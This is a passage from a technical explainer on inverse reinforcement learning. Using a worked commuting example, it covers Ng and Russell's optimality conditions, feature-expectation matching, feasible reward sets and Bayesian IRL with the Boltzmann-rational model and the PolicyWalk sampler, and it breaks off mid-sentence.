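# Inverse reinforcement learning from noisy or aggregate data: what the maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods assume and where they fail

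## Inferring goals from behaviour: the setting and the data it requires

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer specifies a reward and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. IRL reverses this by starting with observed behaviour and looking for the reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first methods for solving it. Economists had been working on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have since arrived at much the same mathematics.

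For example, a commuter named Alice might drive to work each morning by one of two roads. The motorway is faster unless there is a jam, but the coast road has a view of the sea. If she takes the coast road most mornings, a neighbour will conclude that she likes the view enough to accept a longer drive. IRL makes the same kind of inference, but calculates a number for how much the view is worth to her.

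Three methods are standard. Ng and Russell's method looks for rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal, Bayesian IRL computes a probability distribution over rewards, and maximum-entropy IRL matches the average features of the behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. All three were designed for an observer with a complete record of one agent, whose mistakes, if it makes any, follow a simple rule. Many observers have only incomplete or aggregate data, such as a phone log with gaps, a list of journey times or a count of cars.

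### Markov decision processes

All three methods describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in, and the actions are what it can do there. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. They depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, which is what "Markov" means. The reward function R assigns a number to each state (in some versions, to each combination of state, action and next state). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

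A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing. It gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, and a policy that never randomises puts probability 1 on a single action. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it follows π. The Q-value of an action is the same expectation when the agent takes that action first and follows π afterwards:

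$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s'), \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

In every state, an optimal policy has the highest value any policy can reach. $V^*$ and $Q^*$ denote its value and Q-value.

Alice's commute is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose each stretch of road takes ten minutes, every ten minutes of driving has a reward of −1, and every ten minutes of sea view adds w. Home and work have reward 0, the trip ends at work, and γ is 0.9. The motorway is clear with probability 0.8, and she then reaches work after one stretch. With probability 0.2, she first sits in a jam for ten minutes. The coast road has two stretches, both with the view.

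The calculation runs backwards from work. A clear motorway has value −1. A jam has value −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, because the clear stretch still lies ahead. So the Q-value of choosing the motorway at home is

0.9 × (0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1.9)) = −1.062.

On the coast road, the second stretch has value w − 1 and the first has value 1.9 × (w − 1), so choosing the coast road at home has a Q-value of 0.9 × 1.9 × (w − 1), or 1.71 × (w − 1). If Alice doesn't care about the view (w = 0), this Q-value is −1.71 and she should take the motorway. If w is 0.5, it is −0.855 and she should take the coast road. Choosing by coin toss would then have a value of about −0.96, the average of the two roads' Q-values. The two Q-values are equal when w is about 0.38.

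### Russell's problem

*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) restates Russell's version of the inverse problem, in which the observer has three inputs: the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information that reached the agent's senses, and a model of the environment. The observer has the whole MDP except the reward function R, and the task is to find the R that the agent is optimising. For Alice, the inputs would be a log of the roads she took, whatever she knew about the traffic when she set off, and a map with driving times and the one-in-five chance of a jam.

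Most papers call the observed agent the "expert". "Demonstrator" is the more neutral word, since Alice may be no expert at commuting.

The observer must also make an assumption about how the reward leads to behaviour. If Alice always takes the better road, a single morning on the coast road proves that w is at least 0.38, but if she sometimes takes the worse one, it only makes a high w more likely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this assumption the "behavioural model", and each of the three standard methods has its own.

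### Why look for the reward

A copy of Alice's policy may fail to predict her, or to make a car drive as she does, once conditions change. Her colleague Ben values the view at 0.3. With jams on one morning in five, the motorway has a higher Q-value (−1.062) than the coast road (−1.197), so Ben takes it every day. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to one in two, the motorway's Q-value falls to −1.305 and Ben switches to the coast road. An observer who knew Ben's w could predict the switch, but one who had only copied his policy would still predict the motorway.

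Adams and colleagues report experiments by Piot, Geist and Pietquin that support this, with a qualification. When the environment stayed the same and the reward was complicated, estimating the reward first led to worse performance than copying the behaviour directly. When the reward was simple or the environment changed, IRL clearly did better. Their later work found that IRL could outperform copying even with complicated rewards, given a good representation of the reward and of the transitions. So the case for recovering the reward depends largely on expecting conditions to change.

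Economists rely on the same argument. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and Rawat and Rust point out that the tax has varied too little to estimate the effect of a lower one from past behaviour. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish car owners want, and computed how they would respond to taxes nobody had tried. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

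Some researchers use IRL to study the reward, as biologists have done to understand animal behaviour. Others use it because a machine needs a reward that nobody can write down. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer might reward the car for matching the speed of the cars around it, but that leaves out how much room to keep in front and behind, and each such omission requires another round of tuning. Recorded merges by human drivers already show how people make these trade-offs. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a function describing how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16–24%. Owain Evans and a co-author, writing on the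 Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, name Russell as the most prominent proponent of IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

### Some terms from statistics

Suppose an observer considers only two hypotheses, that Alice likes the view (w = 0.5) or that she is indifferent to it (w = 0), and believes that she takes the better road nine mornings in ten. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data. If Alice takes the coast road one morning, the likelihood is 0.9 for the hypothesis that she likes the view and 0.1 for the hypothesis that she is indifferent. The prior is the probability the observer gave each hypothesis before seeing the data, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. To get the posterior, the observer multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the prior probability that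 Alice likes the view was 20%, the posterior after that morning is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. It equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each option, and is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A coin toss between the two roads has an entropy of 1 bit, a nine-to-one split has 0.47 bits, and a choice that never varies has 0.

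A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. If Alice's mornings are independent of one another and her habits stay fixed, the count of seven mornings out of ten on the coast road is sufficient, and the observer doesn't need to know which mornings they were. Whether a statistic is sufficient depends on the model. If Alice tends to change roads out of boredom, the order of the mornings matters too, so the count is no longer sufficient.

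### What the observer may have

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, sort the data that earlier IRL methods use into four kinds and add a fifth. Totals over a population are a sixth. The six kinds are ordered roughly from most to least informative, but the order is not strict, because a position log with small errors can easily contain more information than a set of exact averages.

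The richest data is the whole policy. The observer knows what Alice would do in every state, including states she has never been in, such as a morning when snow has closed the motorway. This is a useful starting point for theory, but it is rare in practice unless the demonstrator is a program that the observer can run at will.

Most IRL methods require exact trajectories. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, so for Alice it is one morning's drive, stretch by stretch, as a perfect satellite tracker would log it. Arora and Doshi define the problem on the assumption that the observer sees every trajectory perfectly. Exact trajectories are attractive partly because the probability of a whole trajectory is a product, with one factor for each choice and one for each transition. If Alice picks the motorway with probability 0.9 and then hits a jam with probability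 0.2, a morning on which both happen has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

Feature expectations are averages. The observer decides which features of a state matter to the reward (here, minutes of driving and minutes of sea view), adds them up along each trajectory and averages over trajectories. If Alice takes the coast road on seven mornings out of ten and finds a clear motorway on the other three, a dashboard that stores only averages would show 17 minutes of driving per trip, 14 of them beside the sea. Many methods discount the later stretches, so that the average over N trajectories becomes

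$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\phi(s^{i}_{t}),$$

where φ(s) lists the features of state s. In ten-minute units that gives 1.467 for driving and 1.197 for the view. When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, these two numbers fix how well Alice's behaviour scores under any weights at all. With the weights from the worked example, her average discounted reward is −1.467 + 1.197w.

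When states are uncertain, the observer still has a step-by-step record, but each entry is a set of probabilities over possible states. Where the two roads run side by side, Alice's phone company might know only that at ten past eight she was on the motorway with probability 0.7 and on the coast road with probability 0.3.

The data may instead contain only one summary per trajectory. The commuter Alice comes from Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, who ask whether anyone could learn her taste in scenery from the duration of her commute alone. In the small example above, a ten-minute drive can only mean a clear motorway, but a single twenty-minute drive could mean the coast road or a jam. A month of twenty-minute drives would show that she prefers the coast road, because a driver who always took the motorway would need twenty minutes only about one day in five. To reason this way, the observer has to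 know how often jams happen and the summary function σ, which turns a trajectory into the recorded number.

Population totals are the least informative of the six. A traffic counter records 700 cars on the motorway and 300 on the coast road, but not who was in them. The daily counts could look much the same whether 300 of the thousand drivers love the sea and take the coast road every day, or all thousand take it on three mornings in ten.

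Full trajectories can be missing for several common reasons. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski mention obstacles that block a sensor's view, the difficulty of measurement (eye movements are far harder to log than mouse clicks) and the storage that full records require. A poker opponent hides cards on purpose, and privacy rules may allow an organisation to release only anonymous summaries.

### Noise in the behaviour and noise in the record

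A surprising entry in Alice's log can come from two different kinds of noise. Behaviour noise means that her actions differ from the best ones. For example, she wants to take the coast road, but she is half asleep, misses the turning and ends up on the motorway. Record noise is a difference between what she saw and did and what the observer's data contain. If she takes the coast road as intended but the tracker places her on the motorway a hundred metres away, the log shows "motorway", just as it does when she misses the turning.

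An observer who confuses noise in Alice's behaviour with noise in the record will get her reward wrong. Suppose Alice takes the coast road every morning and the tracker misplaces her on three mornings in ten. The log then matches that of a driver who takes the coast road only seven times in ten, and an observer who trusts it will underestimate how much she values the view. Behaviour noise can also carry information about her reward that record noise lacks, since the tracker's error rate depends on satellites and hillsides. People tend to make fewer mistakes when mistakes matter more to them, so the rate of Alice's slips is a clue to how much she cares. Both Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL rely on a version of this idea.

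Noise in the record is harder to distinguish from noise in the decision when the demonstrator knows something the observer does not. In an MDP one action is nearly always strictly best, yet people in the same recorded situation choose differently. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually explain this by supposing that each person sees more of the state than the researcher does. For example, if Alice hears on the radio that there has been a crash and takes the coast road, her choice is optimal, but it looks arbitrary to an observer who did not hear the report. This counts as record noise because her decision was sound and the data omit what she knew. However, Rawat and Rust show that, under one common assumption about the hidden information, a person who always chooses optimally has exactly the same choice probabilities as an agent that randomises on purpose. To tell the two apart,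 an observer would need some record of what Alice knew when she left the house, which is the second item on Russell's list and the one that data sets most often lack.

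## Ng and Russell's method: rewards that make the observed policy optimal

Ng and Russell's method has the simplest behavioural model of the three. It assumes that the demonstrator never makes a mistake, so each observed choice rules out every reward under which another action would have been better. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes exactly which rewards remain when the observer knows the transition probabilities and what the demonstrator would do in every state.

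### The condition on the reward

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition in three steps. The reward depends only on the state, so R is a list with one number per state. For each action a, the table P_a gives the probability that a leads from state i to state j in row i and column j. For brevity, they relabel the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is called a₁.

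First, the equation for the value of the demonstrator's policy, written for all states at once, is

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1.

Second, the policy is optimal exactly when no other action, in any state, leads to a better next state on average. The current state's reward doesn't depend on the action, so it drops out of the comparison. This leaves $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$ in every row, for every other action $a$.

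Third, substituting the formula for V gives the theorem. The policy is optimal under R if and only if

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } a \ne a_1.$$

The inverse matrix in the middle equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, where P is short for $P_{a_1}$. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j when the demonstrator starts in state i. Multiplying this matrix by R gives the value of each state. The first factor, $P_{a_1} - P_a$, is the change in the probability of each next state when the demonstrator takes a₁ instead of a. The full product is therefore the advantage of a₁ over a, and the theorem requires that it is never negative.

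Alice has a real choice only at home, so her commute yields a single inequality. Suppose she takes the coast road, and the observer allows a separate reward for each of its two stretches (C₁ and C₂), for the clear motorway (M) and for the jam (J). The condition is then

$$R(C_1) + 0.9\,R(C_2) \;\ge\; 0.98\,R(M) + 0.2\,R(J).$$

If both coast stretches have a reward of w − 1 and the other two have a reward of −1, the inequality again requires w to be at least 0.38. But one inequality does little to restrict four unknown rewards. Alice might dislike the coast road, with a reward of −5 per stretch, and still take it because a jam has a reward of −50.

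A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, since both sides are then zero. This holds for any policy in any MDP, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. The set of rewards that satisfy the theorem's condition is therefore never empty, and it always contains more than one reward.

### Choosing one reward

Ng and Russell add two preferences to get a single answer. The reward should make the demonstrator's action beat the second-best action by as much as possible, and it should be simple, meaning small and mostly zero. Zhu and colleagues write the resulting problem as

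$$\max_R \; \sum_i \min_{a \ne a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1,$$

subject to the theorem's condition and to a limit R_max on the size of each reward. P_a(i) is row i of the table, and ‖R‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the rewards' absolute values. Without the limit, doubling every reward would double the gap, and the problem could have no maximum. The minimum and the absolute values look awkward, but a few extra variables turn the whole thing into a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly and exactly.

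The weight λ sets the price of complexity. With R_max at 1, Alice's programme has these solutions:

| λ | R(C₁) | R(C₂) | R(M) | R(J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 0.98 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.98 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five rows fit her behaviour equally well, so λ alone determines the choice between them. Zhu and colleagues prove that there is always a cut-off above which the method chooses the zero reward, and suggest searching for a λ just below it to get the simplest nontrivial reward. For Alice, that reward puts all the value on the first stretch of the coast road, which implies that she wouldn't mind a wall along the second.

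The preferences can still work well when the observer has a complete policy covering many states. Zhu and colleagues tested the programme on a 16×16 grid in which moves went wrong 10% of the time. It took 1.65 seconds to recover a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 means identical up to scale and an unrelated reward would score about 0. The best policy for the recovered reward matched the true best policy in 94% of states.

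### Large state spaces and sampled trajectories

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so an observer cannot list a reward for each state or check every inequality. Ng and Russell's second algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s). The value of a policy is then V = α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d, where Vᵢ is the policy's value when φᵢ is the only reward, so every inequality is linear in the weights.

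The algorithm checks the inequalities only at a sample of states. It also allows violations, since there may be no useful combination of the chosen features that makes the policy exactly optimal. It adds up the differences in value between the demonstrator's action and the alternative, doubling the negative ones as a penalty. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, describes this as replacing hard constraints with a soft penalty.

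The third algorithm needs only sampled trajectories. The observer uses feature expectations to estimate the demonstrator's value under any reward weights, and does the same for a randomly chosen policy using simulated episodes. A linear programme then finds the weights that maximise the demonstrator's advantage over the comparison policies, again counting any shortfall double. The observer computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the comparison policies, and repeats. Every round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Parr calls the algorithm neither very practical nor efficient, but an important first step.

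*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* tests each version on a small problem. The first is a 5×5 grid where the agent starts in one corner, earns a reward of 1 in the opposite corner, and has a 30% chance of moving at random. The second is the mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it does. In this test, the observer knows the policy and builds the reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. A variant puts a reward of 1 at the bottom of the valley instead. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, the programmer Shaz-5 repeated the work and got a close approximation to the true reward on the grid and a reward with the right overall structure for the car.

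The third experiment is the most informative because it reports numerical results and uses only trajectories. It replaces the grid with a continuous square, where each move covers 0.2 of the width with some noise and the reward is 1 in one corner region. The algorithm received 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps for each policy and fitted the reward as a combination of 225 bell-shaped features. The best policy under the fitted reward differed from the true best policy in 3–10% of cases, but Ng and Russell found no significant difference in how much true reward the two collected. The policies evidently disagreed where the choice hardly mattered. The demonstrators in these tests behaved optimally, so the results give little evidence about how the method handles suboptimal demonstrators.

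### One slip in ten

Suppose a demonstrator starts each episode by choosing between two actions. One leads permanently to state A and the other to state B. In ten episodes, the demonstrator goes to A nine times and to B once.

If A is optimal, R(A) must be at least R(B), and if B is optimal, R(B) must be at least R(A). An observer who treats every observed action as optimal has to accept both conditions, so R(A) must equal R(B), and one error in ten is enough to hide the preference for A. One error in a thousand would have the same effect, because the conditions depend only on which actions occurred, not how often. A probabilistic model of mistakes would treat the same ten episodes as good evidence that A has the higher reward.

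If Alice takes the coast road nine mornings in ten, Ng and Russell's method requires both roads to be optimal, so w must be exactly 0.38, the value at which she is indifferent. This precision is misleading, because the method would also give 0.38 if she took the coast road five mornings in ten.

The soft penalty in the third algorithm helps here, though more or less by luck. Let D be the value of A minus the value of B, and let the rival policies be "always A" and "always B". The demonstrator's policy is worth 0.9D more than "always B" and 0.1D less than "always A". The penalty doubles the shortfall, so the total is 0.7D, and the algorithm correctly favours A by making D as large as possible. If shortfalls counted ten times instead of twice, the total would be −0.1D and the best answer would again be indifference. The factor of two has no connection to how often real demonstrators make mistakes.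 The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reports that Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important subject for further research.

A demonstrator may make conflicting choices because its goal has changed, not because it has made a mistake. An animal in a laboratory task, for example, may head for one place until it finds food and then for another, so the best action in the same spot changes partway through. Zhu and colleagues warn that the programme is then likely to return zero everywhere. They cut the record where the goal changes and estimate a separate reward for each piece, requiring optimality only in the states visited during that piece. This works for a demonstrator who pursues several goals in turn, provided the observer can find the cuts. It doesn't help with the single trip to B, which would become a piece of its own.

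### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed instead for a machine that performs as well as the demonstrator, whether or not it finds the demonstrator's reward. They still assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w*·φ(s), but required only that the demonstrator was trying to maximise it.

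Under that assumption, the expected reward of any policy π is w*·μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. Any policy with the same feature expectations as Alice's therefore has the same expected reward, whether w is 0 or 5, so the observer doesn't need to know w.

Close matches give close performance. If the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1, and the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, then

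$$\lvert w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E \rvert \;\le\; \lVert w^* \rVert_2 \, \lVert \mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E \rVert_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

where μ_E belongs to the demonstrator and π̃ is the learner's policy. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that two vectors' product can't exceed the product of their lengths.

The algorithm resembles Ng and Russell's loop. It starts from any policy, then finds the weights, with length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and searches again. Geometrically, each policy is a point with one coordinate per feature. The algorithm adds points in the direction where the demonstrator's point lies furthest outside those already found, until a mixture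 of them comes within ε of it. The learner follows this mixture by picking one policy at random at the start of each episode and using it throughout.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that with k features it is enough to observe

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is very cautious. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9, ε of 0.1 and δ of 0.05, it asks for about 175,000 trajectories. In practice far fewer can do. On a 128×128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards, the learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a handful of trajectories. Copying the demonstrator's actions directly took many more.

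They also built a driving simulator with no true reward. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. The learner reproduced every style, although a person picked the final policy from the 30 or so the algorithm generated. In the careful style, the demonstrator never crashed and the learner was in collision 0.01% of the time. In the aggressive style, the demonstrator was in collision 12% of the time and the learner 13%.

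Matching can reproduce the behavior in the ten episodes. The learner goes to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1, so it performs exactly as well as the demonstrator under any reward on A and B. But if the trip to B was a mistake, the learner makes that mistake just as often.

Many different policies can have nearly the same averages. One driver might spend the first minute in the right-hand lane and the second in the middle, while another weaves between them every few seconds. The weights are even less certain, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover the true reward. In the fifth driving style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The weights behind the learned policy included a small positive reward for collisions and made the right-hand lane almost twice as bad as the left, though the style calls for neither. Those weights produced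 the right driving on that road, but a car that used them on an emptier road might seek collisions.

### Reporting every consistent reward

More recent work often postpones choosing a single reward and computes the whole set that fits the behaviour, called the feasible reward set. Alberto Metelli and colleagues developed this approach from 2021 onwards. It returns to Ng and Russell's theorem but drops the heuristics that came after it. An observer can see which conclusions hold for every reward in the set. For instance, if Alice's driving costs are known, her trips along the coast imply that w is at least 0.38, but not that she likes the second stretch.

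The strict version has the same problem with slips. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, May 2026) does not require any demonstrator to behave optimally. It describes each demonstrator by the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair, and assigns each one a limit ε. A reward function is feasible for a demonstrator if the demonstrator's average reward under it is within ε of the best possible. With several demonstrators, the observer keeps only the reward functions that are feasible for all of them. Each requirement is linear, so linear programming still works.

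In the ten episodes, with γ at 0.9, the demonstrator spends 81% of its discounted time in A, 9% in B and the rest at the start. If A is better, the shortfall is 0.09 × (R(A) − R(B)). If B is better, it is 0.81 × (R(B) − R(A)). Suppose only A and B have rewards, both between 0 and 1. Setting ε to 0 forces the two rewards to be equal, as before. With ε at 0.09, A can be better by any amount, but B can be better by at most 0.11. Most of the allowed rewards therefore make A better, though the set still includes those that make A and B equal.

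Adding demonstrators either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can shrink toward the rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator, even if no demonstrator in the data is close to optimal. This requires that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task to rule out each false reward, and that the values of ε are close to the true shortfalls.

They tested this on a 20×20 grid with 20 hidden portals that serve as shortcuts. In the harder condition, each demonstrator knew one portal and otherwise walked as if there were none. The score measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the recovered reward, so lower is better. Increasing the number of demonstrators from one to twenty cut the score from 0.389 to 0.043. A version of maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it tends to give high rewards to whatever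 demonstrators do often, and here nearly all of them walked past nearly every portal. The method assumes that mistakes are random, but these demonstrators repeated the same mistakes because they didn't know about most of the portals.

A second test used a small language model and five arithmetic tools, with demonstrators who could each use only one tool correctly. The learned model ranked a fully correct answer above one with at most a single error 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

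The method's weak point is that someone has to choose ε. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large value and lowering it while checking performance on held-out data. A value that is too large rules out almost no rewards, while one that is too small can rule out the true reward. At ε = 0.01, for example, the ten episodes would limit A's lead to 0.11 even if the demonstrator cared only about A. The episodes can't determine ε, because nine trips out of ten to A are what one would expect from either a slightly careless demonstrator with a strong preference or a flawless one who doesn't care where it ends up.

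## Bayesian IRL: a probability distribution over rewards

To tell a careless demonstrator from an indifferent one, an observer needs some idea of how likely each mistake is. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assumes that the demonstrator can make any mistake, but is less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward. Combining this assumption with a prior over reward functions gives a posterior distribution over them instead of a single estimate.

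### The Boltzmann-rational model

Ramachandran and Amir make two assumptions about the demonstrator. It is trying to maximise its total reward, so it isn't, for example, trying out roads at random to see where they lead. Its policy also stays the same over time, so what it does in a state depends neither on the date nor on what it did before. Once the reward is fixed, each action is then independent of all the others, and the probability of the whole record is a product with one factor per action:

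$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a;R)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a';R)\big)}.$$

Researchers now call this the Boltzmann-rational model, after a physics formula of the same form. The choice probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values. If one action's Q-value is higher than another's by g, the odds of choosing it over the other are e^(βg) to 1. The inverse temperature β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows its choices approach optimal.

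Suppose β is 1. If Alice values the view at 0.5, the coast road is better by 0.207 and she takes it 55% of the time. If she values the view at 1, the coast road is better by 1.062 and she takes it 74% of the time. The observer can therefore infer how much she values the view from how often she slips. Ng and Russell's method could not use this information.

### What the model needs from the data

Each factor in the product is for one state-action pair, so the observer must know each state and action exactly. If a tracker puts Alice on the wrong road, the product includes the wrong factor, and the formula doesn't account for such errors.

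The observer also needs the transition probabilities and the discount factor, because Q* depends on both. The demonstrator must know them too. If Ben, who values the view at 0.3, wrongly believed that jams occur every other morning, he would take the coast road, and the observer would infer that he values the view more than he does.

Bayesian IRL requires β to be known and assumes that one reward explains all the recorded behavior. Ramachandran and Amir mention that their method can use evidence from several experts, but this works only if the experts share the same reward. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) points out that fitting one reward to a mixed group gives an average that describes none of its members.

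The observer doesn't need the complete policy, because states without observations add no factors to the likelihood. The order of the actions doesn't matter, and neither do their outcomes, whose probabilities are the same under every reward. The counts of how often the demonstrator took each action in each state are therefore a sufficient statistic. However, modeling actions one at a time introduces label bias into the probabilities of whole paths, a problem that maximum-entropy IRL was designed to avoid.

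### The ten episodes again

Let γ be 0.9 and β be 1. A demonstrator who goes to A stays there, which adds 0.9 × R(A) / (1 − 0.9), or 9R(A), to the reward at the start. Going to B adds 9R(B). If nine of ten trips go to A, the model fits best when the odds in favour of A are 9 to 1, so the gap in Q-values is ln 9, or about 2.20. Dividing by 9 gives R(A) − R(B) ≈ 0.24.

The posterior also shows how uncertain this number is. If the observer initially considers every difference R(A) − R(B) equally likely, the posterior mean of the difference is 0.30, and there is a 95% chance that the difference lies between 0.08 and 0.65. The probability that B is better than A is (1/2)^9, or about 0.2%. On the same data, Ng and Russell's conditions forced the two rewards to be equal.

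### When β is wrong

Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value, so a reward R with β = 1 and a reward 2R with β = 0.5 give the same behaviour. The data determine only the product of β and the reward. An observer who assumes the wrong β gets every reward wrong by the same factor, which does not change the ranking of A and B.

The error does more damage when something else fixes the scale. Suppose Alice takes the coast road nine mornings in ten and the observer already knows that ten minutes of driving cost her 1. Different assumptions about β then lead to very different values for the view:

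| Assumed β | R(A) − R(B) in the ten episodes | Alice's w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 2.95 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Every row predicts the same nine-in-ten split between today's roads, but their predictions differ for what she would do if the coast road were longer. As β goes to infinity, w falls to 0.38, which was Ng and Russell's answer.

Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the true difference between A and B is 0.24 and the true β is 1. An observer who assumes β = 0.1 gives the true reward about 6% of the likelihood of the best-fitting one, so the true reward remains plausible. An observer who assumes β = 10 gives it less than a hundred-millionth, because a demonstrator that reliable would almost never make the trip to B. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues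 (2022) prove more generally that, after a suboptimal choice, an upper bound on the true reward's likelihood falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

They saw the same asymmetry in simulated gridworlds, using a close variant of the model. When demonstrators were very noisy, an observer who assumed β = 1 learned much worse rewards than one who knew the right value, while underestimating β did little harm. They propose a calibration step in which the observer asks the person to pursue a reward they both know, then fits β to the person's choices. With four known rewards and five responses to each, the observer did about as well as one who knew β. But calibration needs a cooperative demonstrator, and it assumes that the person is as careful in the calibration task as in the task being studied.

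### Choosing a prior

The prior determines what the observer believes about states for which the data provide little information. Ramachandran and Amir suggest treating all values between −R_max and R_max as equally likely when nothing is known about the rewards. If most states probably have rewards near zero, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution fits better. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, so it suits problems where a few states have rewards far from zero. For tasks with a goal, they propose a beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range, so that each state is probably either worthless or a goal.

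All of these priors treat the rewards of different states as independent. But in an adventure game where an agent searches a dungeon for treasure, states that differ in a single detail usually have similar rewards. Once the agent has the treasure, for instance, it hardly matters whether the door is locked. Ramachandran and Amir modelled this with an Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, which links the rewards of such states. In their simulated dungeons, it led to significantly more accurate rewards than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

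### The PolicyWalk sampler

With a thousand states the posterior is a function of a thousand numbers, and no formula gives its mean. Ramachandran and Amir estimate the mean with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward functions:

1. Pick a random reward function on the grid and compute its optimal policy.
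2. Pick one of its neighbours on the grid at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the neighbour's rewards. For a fixed policy this only takes linear equations.
4. If some action now beats the policy's choice, update the policy. The old one is usually almost right, so a few rounds of improvement are enough.
5. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two reward functions. Move if the neighbour's is higher. If it is, say, a third as high, move with probability one third and otherwise stay.
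6. Return to step 2. After many rounds, average the reward functions visited.

Keeping track of the policy is much faster than solving the whole planning problem from scratch at every step. Step 5 also uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so any constant that multiplies both cancels.

### A constant that isn't constant

Ramachandran and Amir use this cancellation once too often. They write the denominator of the likelihood as a normalising constant and absorb it into the constant of the posterior, which leaves

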